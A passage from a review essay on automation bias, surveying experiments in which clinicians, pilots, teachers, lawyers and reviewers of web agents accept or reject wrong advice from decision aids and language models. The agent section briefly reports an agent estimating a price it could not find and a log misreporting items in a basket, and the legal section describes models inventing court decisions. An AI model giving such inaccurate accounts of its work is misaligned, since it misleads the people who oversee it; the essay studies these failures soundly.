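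However, the load people experience depends partly on how much they choose to do. A student might skip checking a long list because it looks like too much work, and so experience little load. The finding is therefore evidence against students being overloaded while checking, but it doesn't rule out that people avoid checks that look demanding.

Two other tests of the load explanation in the experiment don't depend on students' choices in this way. Long cases were more demanding but didn't increase automation bias. In a third set of cases, the software interrupted students and made them calculate a dose before they could continue. When the alerts were incorrect, students missed 79.3% of the dangerous medicines in these cases, almost exactly the same as in short cases without an interruption. But a single interruption is mild compared with working conditions on a hospital ward, and the half-finished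 prescriptions stayed on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped.

The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and no real patient could be harmed. Experienced doctors would probably recognise more of the dangers without looking them up, but they would have less time to look up the rest.

### General practitioners who answered first

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, used a different method to test 26 practising British general practitioners. Each doctor read 20 short cases, wrote a prescription for each, and rated their confidence in it. They then saw advice from a simulated computer system and could change their answer. The advice was right in 70% of cases. Goddard and two colleagues published the results as a journal article in 2014.

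The doctors recorded an answer for each case before seeing the advice, which serves as that case's baseline. They were right 50.4% of the time before the advice and 58.3% afterwards. They corrected a wrong prescription in 68 of the 520 cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 27.

These 27 changes were made in 17% of the 156 cases where the system gave wrong advice. This percentage understates the influence of the advice, because the 156 cases include some where the doctor's first answer was already wrong. If doctors were initially right in about half of the cases with wrong advice, as they were overall, they abandoned a right answer in about a third of the cases where they had one. By the same reasoning, they corrected about 38% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right.

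These two rates are so close that the doctors seem to have been hardly any better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Their answers improved overall because most of the advice was good. They seem to have changed their answers when they were unsure, whether or not the advice was right. Their average confidence was 3.8 out of 6 in answers they later changed and 4.5 in those they kept.

The conditions made it hard to judge the advice on its merits. The program gave a recommendation without reasons or evidence, and doctors couldn't reread the case after seeing the advice. When Goddard asked what mattered in the design of such systems, the doctors most often requested the reasoning behind the advice.

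The doctors' own answers were clearly less accurate in the ten cases that experts had rated as hard than in the ten of medium difficulty. But the doctors were not significantly more likely to show automation bias in the hard cases by giving up a right answer. There were only 27 such changes across all the cases, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The doctors may also be unrepresentative, since a mailing company invited 3,005 general practitioners and only a few dozen people registered.

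### Electrocardiograms

A doctor who doubts a machine's reading of an electrocardiogram can look at the tracing, but can't look up the correct reading of that particular tracing in a reference, so the check is quick only for someone who reads tracings well.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose electrocardiogram machines had reported one of these two irregular heart rhythms. The machine was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these wrong diagnoses, or 40%, and 12 patients ended up on anti-clotting drugs they didn't need as a result. These figures don't show how many of the tracings the doctors would have misread by themselves.

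*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports an experiment in which doctors in training read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's interpretation. When the interpretation was wrong, they agreed with it 68% of the time if they saw it, and reached the same wrong conclusion 35% of the time if they didn't. About half of the apparent deference to the computer was therefore due to difficulty in reading the tracings.

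### Language models that cite sources

Language models can now recommend a drug and explain the recommendation. In *PsychBench* (2025), psychiatrists chose medication with and without a model's help. Junior doctors' average accuracy score rose by 14% with the model, while experienced doctors gained almost nothing. Junior doctors also scored 14% higher for accuracy in identifying drugs a patient shouldn't take, but that improvement could easily be due to chance. These averages combine the benefit of good suggestions with any harm from bad ones.

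*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 unaided answers by physicians to clinical questions with the answers they gave after seeing a language model's answer and the sources it cited. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, and gave up the right answer in about 35% of the cases where they had been right and the model was wrong.

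That second figure is close to the estimate for the British general practitioners, but these physicians were much more likely to accept good advice than bad. They also had more information to judge the advice by, since they could look at the sources as well as the answer.

But the sources didn't always help. Physicians rated whether each one supported the model's answer, and their ratings were closely related to what they did next.

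| | No cited source rated as supporting the answer | At least one rated as supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right but gave up the right answer after wrong advice | 8% | 65% |

When physicians found no support in the sources, they rarely followed wrong advice, but they also rejected most of the right advice that would have corrected them. When they found support, they accepted most advice of both kinds. The acceptance rates for right and wrong advice differed by 26 percentage points when physicians found no support and by 12 when they did.

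The figures for wrong advice probably rest on few cases, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of right answers that physicians kept runs from 51% to 78% even before splitting those answers by support. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to read a source as supporting it.

Still, the results suggest that a citation differs from a drug reference in an important way. The medical students used a handbook that had no connection with the alerts, while the physicians got both the answer and the sources for checking it from the model. A physician who reads only those sources may never see the evidence against the answer.

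## Judging a recommendation when the truth comes later

A prescriber who doubts an alert can often settle the matter by checking a drug reference before the patient takes anything. A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading of a mammogram usually can't, because only a biopsy or the next few years will show whether a faint patch was cancer. Until then, the radiologist can only weigh the computer's advice against their own impression, which may also be wrong, so following advice that turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily bad judgment.

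A simplified case shows how much weight advice deserves. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, so its answer is evidence at odds of 4 to 1. If the person's own evidence is independent of the aid's and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the person should overrule the aid only if they were more than 80% sure of the opposite answer before seeing the advice. If the aid is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to 95%. People are rarely that sure about hard cases, so someone who follows this rule will accept many of the aid's errors. But if they judge their own certainty accurately, they will do at least as well overall as someone who ignores the aid or always obeys it.

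### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tailplane stall the pilot pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps. A pilot who misjudges where the ice is can therefore make the stall worse.

In a simulator experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested decision aids for in-flight icing on 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that indicated where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed which actions to take. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to landing, with no way to confirm which surface had iced up.

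The group of pilots who flew without an aid stalled in 30% of encounters. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of encounters when its advice was right and 89% when it was wrong. Compared with no aid, right advice prevented 12 stalls per 100 encounters and wrong advice caused 59, so one wrong answer cancelled the benefit of about five right ones. At these rates, an aid that was wrong more than about 17% of the time would cause more stalls than it prevented.

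Wrong advice did the most harm when the kind of icing was unfamiliar, as the rule about certainty would predict. Pilots who don't know how an iced tailplane feels have little reason to overrule an aid that indicates wing icing. A stall revealed the error within seconds, but by then the pilot had already acted.

Wrong advice also did more harm with the command display, and Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be safer where an aid is imperfect. A follow-up did not replicate this difference, and with only nine pilots in each group, the original result was not strong evidence for one display over the other. Telling pilots how far to trust each answer seems to have helped more. In *Supporting trust calibration*, instructor pilots who saw continually updated figures for the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

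### Cancers that the software did not mark

Some breast-screening software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) explain in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that its designers meant it to draw attention to cancers a radiologist might overlook.

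In an experiment that Alberdi's group published in 2004, readers without the software detected 46% of the cancers that it failed to mark, while readers using it detected only 21%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a similar result from a more recent experiment, in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Both experiments compared aided and unaided reading of the same cancers, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the drop.

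It is tempting to call this complacency, but Alberdi and colleagues found that the effect could coexist with mistrust of the software. They describe three ways in which a reader might come to miss an unmarked cancer:

- The reader searches less of the image. This doesn't require any trust in the software, because false marks also take time to examine and explain, which leaves less time for everything else.
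- The reader decides to recall the woman, then changes the decision because the software has marked nothing. The screening procedure in their study forbade this.
- The reader sees something moderately suspicious and, instead of recalling the woman as usual, waits to see whether the software marks it.

The reader fails to look only in the first case; in the other two, the reader has seen the suspicious area and takes the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless.

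Treating a missing mark as evidence against cancer can be reasonable. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers and leaves half of healthy mammograms unmarked. A missing mark is then five times as likely for a healthy woman as for one with cancer, so a reader who put the chance of cancer at 20% should lower it to about 5%. This would usually be correct in ordinary screening, but it leads to many errors in a test set containing many cancers that the software missed.

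Readers who demanded stronger evidence would also have recalled fewer healthy women. Raising a reader's threshold by about 0.7 standard deviations would lower detection from 46% to 21%. If readers had been recalling 10% of healthy women, the same rise would cut that to about 2%. A detection rate for unmarked cancers doesn't measure this benefit, though a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

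Earlier researchers had concluded that, on average, the software either helped or made no difference. But Alberdi's group found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases.

Newer software seems to help on balance when researchers test it at realistic error rates. The MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. The researchers then had to wait for interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the readers missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-supported reading therefore caught about 81%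 of the cancers, compared with about 74% for standard reading. It did not increase false alarms.

MASAI tested a whole screening procedure, so it can't show how individual readers respond when the AI misses a cancer. Readers may well have overlooked some cancers they would have found without the AI. If so, the extra cancers found with the AI outnumbered the ones they overlooked. But the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

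### Suggested ratings of mammograms

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. They were shown a category suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category for 19.8% of images, moderately experienced readers for 24.8% and very experienced readers for 45.5%. When it was right, all three groups chose the right category about 80% of the time.

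The readers apparently always saw a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided baseline. People often describe the results as a fall in accuracy, which can mislead because it implies that the readers reached 80% on their own. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories also differ only by degree, so a reader torn between two of them risks little by accepting the suggested one.

The influence may depend little on whether people think the advice comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

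### Physicians given faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other half.

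Blinded physicians graded each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the partly faulty set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

The effect on physicians who read a faulty recommendation was probably much larger. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average drop in those cases was 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If only those participants were affected, their average drop in the three cases was about 40 points.

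This trial didn't have an unaided group either, so the gap also includes any help that the control group got from good recommendations. That help may have been small. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and the median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, nearly all of the gap is harm from bad recommendations. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that physicians gain more from language models when they have had training in AI, as the physicians in Pakistan had.

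In Goh's trial, GPT-4 scored 92% when used alone. The physicians would have done much better by copying its answers, so they relied on it too little. Nobody measured why, but *Augmentation or erosion?* plausibly suggests that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, whereas a reader can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot. Physicians who can't tell whether advice is good will sometimes reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

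### Nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online survey panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

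Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1 and a criterion of about 0.5, which means they needed fairly strong evidence before rejecting a recommendation. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, so participants should have been more willing to reject them. But at the same sensitivity, a neutral criterion would have raised the share of correct decisions only from 66% to about 69%. The larger problem was that participants couldn't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones very well.

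They had some sense of which recommendations were wrong. Before learning whether a recommendation was right, they rated their trust in wrong ones about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale. Something similar may have happened in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where physicians tended to give poor ratings to what the paper calls biased responses from a model, yet their answers often stayed the same or got worse after they read those responses. That result is hard to interpret because an unchanged answer may mean only that the physician ignored the model.

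The nurses' results don't show a first-failure effect. The first four recommendations were right. The fifth was wrong, and 41% of participants accepted it, a smaller share than accepted the average wrong recommendation later. This could just mean the fifth case was easy.

The 50% figure also has no baseline, because nobody diagnosed the cases without a recommendation. Diagnosis isn't most nurses' job, and Choudhury and colleagues say they weren't trying to test it. If participants would have been unsure about most of these cases anyway, accepting half the wrong recommendations may reflect guessing more than deference.

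By contrast, Choudhury and colleagues report that the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues relied more on right advice than on wrong advice when classifying images, but mostly trusted their own judgment. That protects specialists from a bad aid, but they also lose most of the benefit of a good one.

### The effect of expertise

Three of the experiments separated people by training or experience. The table shows how often each group was right.

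| Experiment | Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% with advice | 19.8% with advice |
| | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% with advice | 24.8% with advice |
| | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% with advice | 45.5% with advice |
| X-rays of arms and hands (Rainey and colleagues) | Student radiographers | 44.3% before advice, 57.3% after | 59.0% before advice, 49.4% after |
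| | Qualified radiographers | 50.5% before advice, 65.2% after | 68.6% before advice, 64.3% after |
| Autism referrals (Leroy and colleagues) | Trainees | 11 of 16 with advice | 0 of 4 with advice |
| | Fully trained clinicians | 9 of 16 with advice | 4 of 6 with advice |

In all three studies, the more expert group did better when the AI was wrong. The mammogram experiment is the clearest example, because expertise made almost no difference there when the AI was right. Without a baseline, though, we can't tell whether very experienced readers were more willing to overrule the AI or were better at reading the images to begin with. Even they misread more than half of the images on which the AI was wrong.

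The X-ray experiment does have a baseline. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities, first on their own and then with the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and one of its wrong diagnoses had a confidence score of 99.3%.

Students lost about ten percentage points when the AI was wrong and radiographers about four. Radiographers also gained slightly more than students when the AI was right. This looks more like skill at telling good advice from bad than like general scepticism, which would have reduced both the gains and the losses. But the figures for wrong advice are based on 53 answers from students and 39 from radiographers, and the losses could be due to chance.

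The baseline is also flawed, because participants gave their unaided answers about one image at a time but their final answers about the whole examination, which contained two or more views. A fracture invisible from the front may be obvious from the side. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from seeing the other views, which would also hide some of the harm from wrong advice. Rainey and colleagues asked for a fresh opinion on all the images before revealing the AI's diagnosis, which would have been a closer comparison, but they left those answers out of the analysis. Many participants also used their phones, where a fine fracture line is hard to see.

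The autism figures look the most dramatic but are the weakest evidence. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, had 21 clinicians and trainees each read the records of four real children and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

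Only ten decisions involved wrong advice, and a split as uneven as 0 of 4 and 4 of 6 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers also judged each referral by whether an expert had diagnosed autism, but a doctor can sensibly refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

In one case in this experiment, the researchers mistakenly left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Two of the six people who saw the software's suggestion got this case right, compared with three of the six who didn't see it. The seven people who got it wrong must have missed the sentence, doubted it, or set it aside because the researchers had told them to make their own decision. Leroy and colleagues also found that participants tended to be more confident with the software, and were about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

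Choudhury and colleagues found a similar advantage for experience. Clinicians with more than ten years of experience showed a larger difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations. This finding is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 68 people.

Expertise seems to protect people better when they judge a recommendation than when they monitor a system, where Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices. This is probably because expertise helps a person interpret a mammogram they are looking at, but doesn't help if they forget to look at a gauge.

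### Timing, error rates and the reader's own evidence

Studies also differ in when people see the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment, especially when a language model's explanation came first. A radiologist who has already written down an opinion can compare the advice with it, but one who sees the suggestion together with the image, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, may never find out what they would have concluded on their own.

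This may partly explain why advice had less influence in the X-ray experiment, where participants answered first. The change in accuracy from their first answers differed between right and wrong advice by 23 points for students and 19 for radiographers. For mammograms, accuracy itself differed by 60 points for inexperienced readers and 37 for very experienced ones. The comparison is loose because the X-ray question had only two possible answers, so participants who ignored the AI still had a fair chance of being right.

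Answering before seeing the advice only partly protects people from being misled by it. The British general practitioners in Goddard's experiment wrote a prescription first, and still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Deferring less improves decisions only if the advice is poor enough. The physicians in Goh's trial, for example, would have done better by deferring more.

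Nearly all of these experiments used aids that were wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in a clinic. The aids' error rate was 30% in the main part of the mammogram experiment, 43% in the X-ray experiment and 52% in the experiment with nurses. Researchers do this because they need enough errors to study, but it makes the results hard to apply to practice, where the problem could be larger or smaller. People will probably accept a larger share of the mistakes made by an aid that is usually right, because it deserves more trust, but it will also make far fewer of them.

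A high error rate can make people more careful only if they notice it. The nurses learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right. Rainey and colleagues never told their participants the correct diagnoses, but the average trust rating fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 over three examinations. Without the diagnoses, participants could judge the AI mainly by whether it agreed with them. This works when they are usually right themselves, but a radiographer who misreads a difficult X-ray will count a correct diagnosis against the AI.

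The strength of people's own evidence may explain more of the variation than any other factor. The X-rays that the AI got wrong happened to be easier for participants. Before any advice, students were right on 59% of them, compared with 44% of those that the AI got right, and radiographers showed the same pattern. Participants therefore had relatively good grounds for disagreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and the wrong advice did limited damage.

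In the 2004 mammography experiment, readers working alone found fewer than half of the cancers that the software left unmarked, so these were hard for people as well as for the software. Someone who half-notices a faint shadow has little reason to doubt the software when it leaves the shadow unmarked. Choudhury and colleagues found the same tendency in their exploratory analysis, where trust differed less between right and wrong recommendations for cases that participants considered difficult.

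A second opinion from an aid is therefore most useful when its mistakes fall on cases that people find easy. Its overall accuracy doesn't show where those mistakes fall. Two aids could each be right 90% of the time, but one might miss obvious fractures that any radiographer would spot, while the other misses hairline fractures that most radiographers would also miss. Radiographers would correct most of the first aid's mistakes and hardly any of the second's.

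## Checking the work of language models

People who check a language model's output often have much better evidence than a radiographer who doubts an AI's diagnosis. The radiographer can only look again at an image that both of them may have misread. When a language model gives a number, the correct one may be in a table on the same screen, or in a public database that takes a minute to search. But checking an answer that a model put together from a dozen websites can take as much work as finding it without the model.

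### Answers that people can work out from the screen

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a very easy check. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each marked right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark.

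A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points off. When the suggestion was too low, teachers' own marks were still an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. When the suggestion was too high, they were off by 1.9 and 1.8 points, respectively. Teachers could have removed the whole error by counting to five, but on average they removed only about a third to a half of it.

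The AI label made a clear difference only to marks that were too low. Goulas and colleagues report that it left teachers 22% further from the fair mark after adjusting for factors such as age and experience, and about 14% further without the adjustment. Either way, the label explains only a small part of the problem, since nearly half of the error remained even when teachers thought a colleague had made it.

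Some of the distance may have causes other than a failure to check. Nobody marked these exercises without a suggestion, so we don't know how the teachers would have graded unaided. Several teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading, so a teacher who gives a struggling student 4 instead of 2 may have counted the answers correctly and raised the grade on purpose.

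The paper's explanation for the label's effect is also questionable. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, both when the mark was too low and when it was too high.

In a larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves. The table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, of which four were wrong.

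| Type of error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Mistyped figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules about which emissions count | 31% |

People can catch the first two types of error by finding the right cell and comparing the numbers. To catch the third, they have to understand the rules. There was no group without AI suggestions, but responses to another table suggest that the low rate had more to do with the rules than with deference to the AI. The AI's figure in that table was right, though only someone who knew two ways of counting emissions from electricity could tell. Only 21% of people accepted it, and people who were deferring to the AI would have accepted it.

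Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time.

The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This made no difference to how well people checked the rest. But students in the life-support simulation became much better at noticing missed alarms after experiencing some in training. The experimenter had made sure those students knew about the failures, whereas the online workers had to notice the early errors for themselves.

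Half of the participants also had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They missed more errors than the others but rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66%). They seem to have needed stronger evidence before flagging a figure, which signal detection theory calls a higher criterion. Beck and colleagues think people were avoiding the extra work, which fits the idea that people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. Alternatively, some may have looked for a replacement figure and discovered that the original was right. That would explain why they rejected fewer correct figures, but not why they missed more errors.

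A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of participants, worth an average of less than 8 pence per person for the whole task, had no clear effect. A larger bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments.

A week earlier, about 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations should consider such attitudes when choosing reviewers. This seems premature, because more than half of the figures were wrong, which favours suspicious reviewers. The sceptics also tended to reject more of the correct figures, so they might have been the less accurate group if the AI had been right 95% of the time.

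### Invented legal citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations. People keep citing these decisions in court, even though a quick database search would show that they don't exist.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about material hallucinated by AI. The list had an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

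These numbers can't show how often lawyers catch invented cases. The list leaves out those that lawyers delete before filing and those that nobody notices. The tripling since December could reflect more use of AI, more careless use, or judges and opponents who have learned to look for invented cases.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers had only a limited subscription for legal research, so they used ChatGPT, and their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these, the passenger's lawyers submitted what they said were copies. According to Charlotin, ChatGPT had written the copies too. As with the Aeroperú crew who asked air traffic control for their altitude, the lawyers' second source of evidence depended on the first. In 2023 the judge sanctioned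 two of the lawyers.

In other cases, nobody checked the output. In *Garner v. Kadince*, decided in Utah in May 2025, a law clerk had used ChatGPT to write part of a petition. Charlotin records that neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before filing it, and that they said they hadn't known AI was used. The opposing side then showed that one of the cited cases wasn't in any official database.

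A lawyer may rely on a language model without having set out to use one. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case in the High Court. The case reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Nearly all of the studies it reviewed measured reliance, and few measured doubt directly. The legal cases suggest why doubt matters. Checking whether a case exists is easy, so the failure must usually be that nobody thinks to check. Experiments can easily miss this failure, because asking people whether an output is correct gives them a reason to doubt it. People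 may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in experiments, even when the errors are just as easy to confirm.

A brief can cite a real case and still misdescribe it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants pointed out in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed the law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool and filed a corrected brief the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A word search can expose an invented quotation, but someone has to read the decision to catch a wrong paraphrase.

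### Code and mathematical proofs

Programmers can check some code by running it. A test runs the code on a particular input and compares the result with the correct one, which makes an error on that input quick to spot. Suppose an online shop gives a discount on orders of $50 or more, and the tests cover orders of $40 and $60. The code could pass both tests and still refuse the discount on an order of exactly $50. Without a test for that amount, a reviewer has to find the mistake by reading the code.

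Tests help less with errors that appear only when someone uses the program in an unexpected way. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code that contains a security vulnerability. Such code may do everything the programmer asked for and fail only when an attacker sends an input that nobody thought to test. Tests can also contain the same mistakes as the code. If a model misunderstands a discount rule and writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass.

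In mathematics, a check can cover every case. Until recently, other mathematicians had to read a long new proof to check it, which could take months. A proof checker such as Lean can now do most of this work if the proof is written in the checker's language. Language models have made checking proofs this way much more common because they can write both the proof and its formal version.

A proof checker can determine whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. Someone might write this in Lean as the claim that x³ + y³ − z³ is never 0. But when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result can't go below zero, so 2 − 8 is 0. The numbers 1, 1 and 2 then give 1 + 1 − 8 = 0, and Lean would accept a valid disproof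 of the claim, even though this doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem.

A person therefore has to compare the formal statement, along with any new definitions it uses, with the theorem described in the paper. They also need to look for added assumptions, because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything. Referees are used to looking for mistakes in the argument, but here the mistake would be in what is being proved.

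### Work done by agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check this kind of work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, showed them a running log of its steps along with screenshots of the websites it had visited.

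In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in whenever they liked. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, went wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three found the correct answer.

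Another participant believed, based on a log entry, that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket visible in the browser contained only two.

Whether something was an error sometimes depended partly on what the person wanted. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted to handle it differently. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to adjust what counted as correct when people changed their minds.

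In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7 minutes 7 seconds |
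| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4 minutes 54 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9 minutes 2 seconds |

The specification seems to help people catch wrong answers best, but each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the wrong answers shown with the specification may have been easier to catch. People also spent the most time on it. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

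The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original log and four with a new display, which added a specification to the log and linked each item to the relevant step. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two formats. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

Accuracy was 73% with the original log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The two extra correct judgments were both on right answers that people had rejected with the original log.

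When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original log, though the study was too small to be sure that the display made them faster. When they missed an error, they rated their confidence in their decision at 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the log. Participants using the log were more confident when they accepted right answers, at 5.0, while those using the new display were about equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted. This could matter more than the time saved, because people often use their confidence to decide whether to look further.

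The design of the display may explain this. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but based them on the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. The ticks therefore looked like the result of a check but were not independent evidence.

Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday use, and it would often defeat the purpose of having an agent. One pointed out that they could confirm particular facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search had been complete. Prescribers have the same difficulty with a missing alert. People can check a fact the agent found by looking at the page it came from, but they have to search again to discover a better source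 that it missed.

### Questions that are hard for people and models

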